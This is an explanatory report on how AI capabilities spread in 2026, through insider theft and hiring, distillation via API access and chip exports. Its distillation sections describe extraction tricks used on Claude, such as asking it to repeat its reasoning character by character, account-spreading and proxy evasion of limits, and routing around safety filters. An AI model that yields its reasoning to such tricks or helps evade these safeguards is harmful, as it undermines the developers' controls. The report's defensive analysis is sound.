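Compartments that let colleagues see only a summary should protect a recipe with hundreds of settings, because the summary can omit nearly all of them. They work less well for a short idea such as "put the hardest texts last". If the summary shows that hard texts help only near the end of training, the colleague has learned the secret.

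### How open the laboratories have been

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters, whose story The Indian Express carried, that some OpenAI staff were complaining about security before the company released ChatGPT in 2022. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The repository's size and complexity may once have given some protection, but AI agents can now search it.

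OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly. The executive leading a new security effort moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to it in August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources.

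The two accounts are compatible if practice has improved or if the critics and the company mean different things by "sensitive". An incident in July gives the critics some support. The security firm Hacktron AI said three of its researchers had used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and had reached the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks. When a repository is open to most engineers, an outsider needs only one engineer's account to read it. This would put the shared code near ISL1 or ISL2 on RAND's scale, even if OpenAI protects its separate repositories much better.

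Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, told a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies had infiltrated both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* gives no evidence for the claim. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them, a rate of one spy in 4,300 would give a 90% chance of at least one spy. The rough rate for known spies at the Manhattan Project was higher than that. This makes the claim plausible, but it does not show that the claim is true or that such a spy could reach anything important.

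### What has reached the courts

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, is the clearest case of an insider who took AI secrets. He began uploading files about the company's supercomputing data centres to a personal account in 2022, according to the indictment described in ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology while working with Chinese*. He avoided detection partly by pasting the material into a notes application on his work laptop and converting the notes to PDFs before uploading them. Within weeks of the first uploads, a Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer. He later founded another company in China. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at Google to make it look as though he was at work.

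Google discovered his outside role only in late December 2023, three days after he resigned, when it learned that he had appeared at a Beijing investor conference as the head of one of the companies. The FBI arrested him in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice (2025) announced a wider indictment that added economic espionage, and a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026.

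It is less clear how much the theft helped anyone in China. In 2024 prosecutors did not allege that Ding had given either company specific data from Google, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With AI Tech Theft for Chinese Firms* (2024). The files also described the machinery for training models, so a recipient would still have needed chips and engineers. ISL3's limits are meant to stop copying like Ding's, and its monitoring might have caught him sooner.

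The OpenAI case is still open, and the charge is narrower. On 30 September 2026, the company's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI identified an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, as the person responsible and dismissed him, and federal agents arrested him on 9 October. Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that he allegedly used AI chatbots to help program the device. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

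Prosecutors charged Alfozan, a Saudi national, with illegally intercepting oral communications, but have not charged him with spying or stealing trade secrets. In October, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, they persuaded the judge to detain him by citing a one-way ticket to Riyadh and his contacts with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI venture. By mid-November they told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November the judge said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," and ordered his release on a $1 million bond.

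At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. An engineer may have such material for legitimate reasons, so its presence alone does not show theft. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and faces up to five years in prison. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

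Whatever his motive, the recorder supports the experts who wanted physical protection. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that the room hosted discussions of technical research and product plans, and restricting access to files would not have stopped a microphone from recording them. The recorder also supports regular searches, which are cheap. The Justice Department believes somebody installed it around 28 September, two days before OpenAI found it. By contrast, a Soviet listening device inside a carved wooden seal at the US embassy in Moscow went unnoticed from 1945 to 1952.

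Companies also sue over staff who change jobs. OpenAI and Apple have been in litigation over claims that recruits took confidential files to their new employer, and Elon Musk's xAI made a similar claim against an engineer who went to OpenAI. In these civil suits, a company asks a court for damages or for an order against using the material. A lawsuit does not prove that the engineer took anything, and rivals have other reasons to sue, such as discouraging further departures. For American law to treat the information as a trade secret, the company must also show that it took reasonable measures to keep it secret. A laboratory that lets most of its staff read a method may therefore find it harder both to guard the method and to win in court.

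Nearly all these cases involve files or a device, because investigators can find these and show them to a jury. Somebody who memorises a method and describes it over dinner leaves no such evidence. Court records therefore provide little evidence about the kind of leak that worried RAND's experts most. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Axios (*Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle*, 2024) that such theft is hard to catch without constantly filming employees or checking them every time they leave. Neither measure would reveal what an employee remembers.

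### Leaving for a rival

Most people who take know-how to a competitor break no law. California, where most of the leading American AI developers are based, has refused since 1872 to enforce contracts that stop people from practising a lawful trade, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 this has applied even to agreements that employees signed in other states. California courts also reject the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", under which a judge can bar someone from a new job that he or she could hardly do without using the old employer's secrets. At ISL5 a researcher may have to wait before moving between compartments of a company, but in California that researcher could resign and start work at a competitor the next day.

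The former employer can still sue over secrets that the researcher takes or uses. But the law allows people to use their general skill and experience, which in a young field are hard to distinguish from secrets. Knowledge of failures is especially hard to police, because a researcher who knows that an expensive approach does not work can save a new employer months just by not suggesting it.

Studies of the chip industry suggest that hiring spreads knowledge. In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999), Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut compared patents with the careers of the engineers who held them. They found that engineers who moved between firms helped carry knowledge around a region, above all in Silicon Valley. In *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), Jaeyong Song, Almeida and Geraldine Wu studied engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. The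 foreign firm was more likely to build on the former employer's inventions if the engineer's expertise was far from the foreign firm's own. This suggests that followers learn most from a recruit in the fields where they are behind, which would make containment harder. Both studies rely on patents, which are public, so they may miss much of the knowledge that moves in secret.

Michigan began to enforce non-compete clauses in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009) that the state's inventors then changed employers about 8% less often than those in comparable states, and that the effect was stronger for people with specialised skills. The clauses might therefore hold back a larger share of AI researchers, who are highly specialised, but most job moves in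 Michigan evidently continued.

A non-compete clause can be useful even if it only delays a researcher's move to a rival. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-compete periods of up to a year for some staff in Britain. Open-weight models now follow the best closed ones within months, so many of the methods a researcher knew would lose much of their value before the year was over.

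Without such clauses, the delay depends mostly on how many people know the method. Suppose that 100 people know it, 15% of them leave each year, and a third of the leavers join competitors. Five people who know the method then join competitors each year, the first after about two and a half months on average. If only 20 people know it, the average wait is a year. Some of them will keep the method secret, but a company that relies on this has no way to check.

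A government that wants to keep a method from a foreign state should care somewhat even when a researcher who knows it only moves from one San Francisco company to another. Every such move creates another place from which a spy could steal the method, and the new employer may guard it less well.

### Keeping researchers at home

China has tried to keep AI know-how from leaving the country by restricting travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about Chinese progress, and that the US might detain them as bargaining chips. The guidance was not a general ban, but people who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they came back. The following month The Information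 reported that DeepSeek had barred some of its staff from travelling abroad freely and that its parent company was holding their passports.

RAND's higher levels include similar rules, but an American laboratory can impose them only on people who agree to keep working there, while a state can also impose them on people who have resigned. Travel limits make it harder for foreign companies to recruit Chinese researchers and for foreign spies to meet them, but they do not prevent online contact or theft inside China.

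Travel limits do even less to contain what companies disclose themselves. DeepSeek had published R1's training method a month before the reported guidance, so any rival could read it without meeting anyone who had worked on it. Travel limits can protect unpublished work and the practical skill that papers leave out. But they also keep Chinese researchers away from conferences and visits where they might learn from others. China has gained from know-how coming in, including from former engineers of the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML.

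## Can control over who uses a model stop its capabilities spreading?

Even if a developer protects its weights and keeps its staff, a rival can copy some of its model's abilities by collecting enough of the model's answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation. To prevent it, developers restrict who can buy access and how much of the model's work customers see. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government all accused Chinese companies of evading such controls on a very large scale.

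### From answers to a second model

A distiller needs a weaker "student" model, which can be an open-weight model or one of its own, and a large set of questions. It sends the questions to the stronger "teacher", saves the answers and throws out the bad ones, for example by running the code or checking the sums. It then trains the student to predict the saved answers token by token, a token being a word or part of a word. If x is the question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

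L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the student gave to the token that the teacher wrote. A token to which the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to L. If training raises that chance to 90%, the token adds only 0.1. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. They also have an advantage over outsiders, because they can see the probability the teacher gave to every possible token, while a customer usually sees only the text.

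A model trained on another model's answers picks up its style more easily than its abilities. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the small models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training data did not cover.

Reasoning ability can transfer much better if the student model is trained on the teacher model's reasoning as well as its answers. DeepSeek reported in its 2025 paper on R1 that it had trained a medium-sized open-weight model on about 800,000 examples, most of which included R1's reasoning. The student scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. The same base model reached only 47% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning without a teacher. More training might have narrowed the gap.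 DeepSeek also had full access to R1's reasoning because it owned the model.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged". A laboratory gains most in areas where it has not yet built its own training process, because quickly buying answers from the leading model can improve its results there enormously.

### Raising the price of a copy

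Developers hide their models' reasoning partly for this reason. A student who sees only the answer to a competition problem learns much less than one who sees the pages of working behind it. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as saying that reasoning transcripts are the most valuable data for copying a model.

Distillers have tried to make models reveal their reasoning. Some of the tricks are simple, such as telling Claude to repeat its reasoning character by character. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, one laboratory tested 12,000 requests, each with a different trick. Others asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, which gives usable training text even if it isn't the reasoning that produced the answer.

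Hiding a model's reasoning does not stop every kind of copying. Without seeing that reasoning, a distiller can still have the teacher model write thousands of tasks for a student model to practise on, or grade the student's attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes both methods. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

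Cost is a small obstacle to distillation. If a distiller buys 10 million answers of 2,000 tokens each at $25 per million tokens, it pays $500,000, while training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The distiller must also pay for its own base model and the chips to train it.

Usage limits make the distiller spend accounts as well as money. To collect N answers from accounts that each allow q answers a day and survive for d days, it needs

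accounts = N / (q × d)

If each account is limited to 200 answers a day and lasts a month, a distiller needs about 1,700 accounts to collect 10 million answers. If the developer closes each account within two hours, a distiller who sends queries at a steady pace needs 600,000. A distiller who uses each account's full daily allowance before it is closed still needs 50,000.

### Why heavy use is hard to read

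A single request from a distiller can look ordinary. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete reasoning. A company that sells data analysis might send the same prompt all day. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill.

Spreading requests over more accounts hides this pattern. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer with an AI coding assistant could easily exceed.

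Moonshot's alleged method was even harder to spot. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Moonshot secretly forwarded nearly 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of under six requests per account per day. The requests also looked like those of real users because they came from Moonshot's customers, who believed that its Kimi model was answering them.

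### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI sent a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February. The company said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from (The News, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*). It also mentioned "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences (Taipei Times, 2026).

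Anthropic followed on 23 February with figures for three companies, counting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. The table lists Anthropic's February counts alongside the September counts, as relayed by Infobae.

| Developer | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
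|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |

The other two laboratories were Xiaomi and SenseTime. The Alibaba campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. The June and September counts for Alibaba cover overlapping weeks, so they can't be added together.

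US officials made similar accusations. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in memorandum NSTM-4 that foreign entities based mainly in China were distilling American models in "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". On 8 September the National Security Agency and other agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). On 30 September OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign dating back to July, with related activity across more than 15,000 users. It attributed the core of this activity to people linked to Moonshot.

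Of the accused companies, Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters about the February memo. Alibaba did not immediately respond about the September figures, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the White House memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's open models.

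Outsiders can check almost none of this. Anthropic says it identified the three companies in its February report with high confidence from the requests' IP addresses, metadata and infrastructure. In some cases, other firms that had seen the same behaviour confirmed it. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. But IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data. Similar answers from two models do not prove copying either, since both may have learned from the same public text.

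Two American companies and several government agencies have made compatible claims. Their agreement is some evidence that the claims are true, but it is weaker evidence because we don't know how far the agencies relied on what the companies told them. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion. It supports export controls on chips, and it argues that China's progress looks like a failure of those controls only because people overlook how much of it came from American models.

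### How much distillation could explain

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much capability was transferred. As few as 1,000 good examples have taught a model useful habits of reasoning, while millions of poor or repetitive answers might add almost nothing. If each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba produced 1,000 usable tokens, the total would be 151 billion. DeepSeek trained the base model behind R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about a hundred times as many. Copied answers could therefore supply only a small part of the text for a large model's initial training, but more than enough for the later stages, which teach it to reason, write code and use tools. Anthropic says the distillers targeted these skills.

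Opinions differ about how much distillation helped. In written testimony to a House committee, the policy analyst Yusuf Mahmood said that DeepSeek had used a distillation attack to create R1. Kratsios was more cautious and said that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a Just Security article that argues for sanctions on the laboratories, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any of them.

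Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is the most worrying example. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled hacking skills from American models while developing it, by training it on their answers. A US government testing centre later judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far, and Anthropic found its safeguards easy to get round. We don't know how good GLM-5.3 would have been without the copied answers, and only Zhipu could find out, by training it again without them.

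How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones does not show whether controlling access limits the spread of capabilities, because the lag reflects distillation and every other route by which they spread. It would be better evidence if the lag grew after American developers all made copying much harder at about the same time, but so far they have tightened their defences one at a time.

### Checking customers and linking accounts

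Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Distillers get around this restriction through proxy services, which open accounts under false names, pay with stolen cards, and resell access. When Anthropic closes one account, the service switches to another. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some proxies also save the conversations that pass through them and sell them as training data, so a distiller may not need to query the American developer's model at all.

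In response, Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which the proxies had exploited most. Stricter identity checks should stop fake customers, but they do much less against stolen credentials, because the stolen account belongs to a real company that has already passed the checks.

The same weakness lets people use a model directly without copying it. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In one case, someone reached Claude Opus 5 through a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers and used it to draft a grant application for work on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, which took about an hour. Anthropic could close the account afterwards, but the user would still have the application.

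Limits on what a model will answer worked better in another case. A researcher outside the United States was planning work on bird flu that could have made the virus more dangerous. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked such requests, so the researcher used two of its weakest models, which Anthropic judged gave mostly clerical help. The filters did not stop other work, on toxins, where the same knowledge could lead to a medicine or a weapon. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer help with advanced biology only to users it has vetted.

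Linking accounts to each other helps against a distiller who can open new ones at will. Anthropic looks for shared payment methods, matching schedules and repeated prompts, then closes the whole group. Companies could do this better together, because one distiller may divide its requests among several of them. The leading American developers have exchanged some warnings through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but their lawyers worry that antitrust law may forbid competitors to share such information. NSTM-4 promises government help with this. The Just Security article proposes going further, with official guidance like the 2014 statement that US agencies issued to reassure companies about sharing cybersecurity warnings.

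### Did the defences work?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026). Early measurements suggested that distillers were collecting 90% to 99% less data. Anthropic had introduced a two-stage filter that recognises attempts to extract reasoning, and had stopped new accounts from editing the record of Claude's earlier responses. It also imposed tighter limits on repeat offenders and, from 24 September, charged for some blocked requests.

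The filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, though at Anthropic's scale this may still affect many customers. Some developers had to change their software to fit the new rules. Anthropic also says it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic. A company with less money or a smaller market share might not accept that loss.

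Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects. If, for example, it had been detecting 80% of extraction and the new defences stopped 99% of that, the total would have fallen by only 79%, assuming the undetected 20% continued. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to evade the new defences, and it expects the contest to continue.

The distillers may also have switched to another company's models. According to IBTimes UK, The Information reported that Anthropic's restrictions pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI, whose defences people considered looser. Its sources said both companies relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, to train their latest releases. None of the three companies had confirmed this. If the report is true, Anthropic protected Claude but did little to contain the capability,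 because the distillers could train on another strong model instead.

### Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can avoid most of this by not selling its best model to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. These organisations were to use the model's hacking skills to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. In early June Anthropic added more organisations, including some in Europe.

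According to press reports, outsiders gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor. A restricted release depends on the security of everyone who receives the model and the firms that work for them, and the developer can vet only some of these people. But the intruders reportedly could only use the model and did not obtain its weights. Anthropic could therefore end their access, which it couldn't have done if they had stolen the weights.

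The restriction seems to have worked against distillation. Up to August, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, though it had seen attempts on models that anyone could buy. A small group of known customers is easier to monitor, and unusual volumes of use stand out.

Restricting who could use Mythos Preview did not stop OpenAI from developing similar capabilities on its own. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. By May, about a month after Mythos Preview's release, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it by completing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs. Ten runs are too few to compare the models precisely, since 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but they are enough to show that GPT-5.5 could complete the attack. OpenAI must have been developing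 GPT-5.5 well before Mythos was announced in April, so it probably learned little from the announcement.

The restriction still has some value. OpenAI also reserved some of GPT-5.5's cyber functions for vetted users, so it would take longer than the one-month gap between the two American laboratories for any criminal to be able to get the same tool. How much longer depended on both companies continuing to restrict access.

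### Selling the model without the dangerous part

OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra to the public in September, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber abilities. This arrangement lets far more people benefit from the rest of the model, but it relies on filters to recognise dangerous requests, whereas the release of Mythos Preview relied on choosing the right recipients.

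A filter can also protect the blocked skill from distillation. Anthropic had taken a similar approach with Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with safeguards for general use. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking skills, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and one from another company. Zhipu still learned something from those models, so the filter probably reduced what it obtained without entirely preventing the copying.

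Customers can still buy any answers that the filter doesn't block. If DeepSeek and Moonshot did train on Astra's answers, they could have acquired general programming and planning skills, which are also useful for hacking. Keeping Astra from the public would have protected those skills better, but it would also have denied them to everyone else.

### What the US government ordered

Most of the US government's actions in 2026 were either voluntary or aimed at the distillers. NSTM-4 committed the government to share information with American developers, help them develop good defences and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. It did not restrict whom developers could serve. On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that, if enacted, would require the government to name those responsible within 180 days and allow the president to freeze their property.

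An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement under which the government sees certain models before any other outside partner, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. A classified threshold determines which models are covered. A developer that agrees gives officials time to look for dangers, but outsiders cannot tell what would make a model too dangerous to release.

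Ten days later, on 12 June, the government issued a compulsory order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed Anthropic by letter to suspend all access to Fable 5, launched three days earlier, and Mythos 5 "by any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government cited national security, and it disagreed with Anthropic about an apparent way round the model's safeguards. Anthropic cut off all its customers, Americans included, to avoid the difficulties of complying. An online service does not normally know its users' citizenship, so Anthropic would have had trouble quickly separating foreign users from Americans.

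After a meeting at the G7 summit, President Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a threat to national security, and the two sides began work on a way to judge how serious a flaw in a model is. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. The order therefore held back one model for a limited time. It also showed developers and foreign customers that the US government could cut off access to a model overnight.

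A ban on foreign nationals has an obvious gap as a barrier to distillation. The proxy services that Anthropic describes already used false identities and credentials stolen from legitimate customers, many of whom would have kept their access under such a ban.

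## Have export controls on chips and other equipment held rivals back?

A company that trains on the answers of another company's model still needs chips to do it. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. It ran a similar embargo against the Soviet bloc for more than 40 years, which is the longest test of whether such controls work.

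### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, started work in January 1950. Its members were the United States, most of the other NATO countries and, from 1953, Japan. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, CoCom had no treaty basis or enforcement power and probably began as an unwritten gentlemen's agreement.

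The members kept three lists of restricted goods: munitions, nuclear items, and industrial products with military uses, such as jet engines and computers. A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed product to a communist country needed every member to approve an exception. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States wanted the strictest embargo but made about half of the requests, partly because many were for computers, in which American firms led the world.

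The Soviet Union also acquired a lot of Western technology without permission. Between 1976 and 1980 its collectors met more than 3,500 requests from Soviet industry for Western hardware and documents, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), and the Soviets estimated that export controls covered about 70% of what they acquired. By 1990 most of the technology came through third countries. Some buyers there shipped restricted goods on to the Soviet bloc, and some countries outside CoCom made similar products and sold them legally.

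In the best-known breach, the sellers sent equipment directly to the Soviet Union instead of routing it through another country. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviets milling machines that could cut complex shapes along nine axes, and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. Soviet factories used them to mass-produce quieter propellers, which made submarines harder to track. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* reports that the Norwegian trade ministry listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and the Japanese trade ministry registered the machines as older models that CoCom did not restrict.

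Toshiba's sale of machines to the Soviets was worth $17 million, and some in Washington put the damage at $30 billion. The American diplomat Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, traces the larger figure to a claim that the US Navy would have to replace all its nuclear submarines. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1985 that the Soviets had been working on quieter submarines since about 1975. *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, also in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Norwegian police found French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviets 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. The Toshiba machines probably helped the Soviets make their submarines quieter, but nobody knows how many years they saved.

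It is just as hard to say how long CoCom as a whole delayed the Soviets. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated that the American lead in computing ranged from three years for internal memory to more than ten for the best magnetic storage. The National Academies found the Soviets at least 5 to 10 years behind in most key military technologies in 1990, and found no sign that Soviet acquisitions of Western technology had reduced the West's lead.

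The embargo explains at most part of these gaps, because the Soviet economy would have fallen behind anyway. In 1986 the CIA estimated that Soviet semiconductors trailed American ones by eight to nine years, but it mostly blamed Soviet management and thought export controls were only "possibly" a cause. Soviet industry made poor use of the equipment it had. According to Merton, Xerox sold the country 4,000 photocopiers, yet a 1975 survey found 85% of design offices still copying drawings by hand. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all competing for the same IBM computer.

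### Why chips are easier to control than software

CoCom at one point restricted typewriters, which many countries could make. AI chips are a much better target. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) begins its case for controlling them by pointing out that a handful of factories produce nearly all the high-end chips, and that a few suppliers provide the memory and the machines those factories need.

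The chips are also hard to hide in large numbers. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips weighs about 130 kg, so 100,000 chips need 12,500 servers, which together weigh about 1,600 tonnes and take more than 100 megawatts to run. The weights of a leading open-weight model, by contrast, take up about 1 TB and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres.

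This advantage applies mainly to training. Running a leaked model takes only a few chips, so chip controls do little to limit who uses it.

### What the United States allows in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, updated the original chip rules of 7 October 2022 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, including the H20, to stay within the new limits, but the government restricted the H20 too in 2025. It allowed some H20 sales again from August of that year, according to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026).

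In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption that officials would refuse a licence with case-by-case review. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to customers in the United States, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing and a 25% tariff. The H200 was then about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips to China.

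Few H200s reached China at first, partly because the Chinese government delayed them to favour domestic chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the three months to 25 October 2026. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because $2.4 billion pays for fewer than 100,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 each, and sales in the previous quarter were much smaller. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the revenue, or the count may be too high.

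On 16 November the Bureau extended the controls to rented computing. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

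989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP, and 12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This matches the figure of about 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and linked sites count together towards the limit. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the rule presumes that the exporter knew it needed a licence.

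The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that file reports. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will judge the data-centre licences case by case and have not said what criteria they will use. In practice, the rule could therefore limit Chinese renting strictly or loosely.

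### How chips and computing power get through

Smugglers mostly set up a company in a permitted country, buy the chips legally and send them on, which is the method that defeated CoCom. In November 2025 the US Justice Department charged a group with moving chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. The defendants allegedly used a Florida company presented as a property business to export 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips before agents stopped later shipments.

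In March 2026 the department charged three people with illegally sending China $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology. One was a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The value is alleged, but the two cases differ so much in size that the number of prosecutions is a poor measure of the volume of the trade.

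Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled to China are very uncertain. A 2025 CNAS study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* relays reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals worth more than $100 million each. Researchers have to infer such figures from court cases, press reports and sellers' offers, so they leave out undetected networks.

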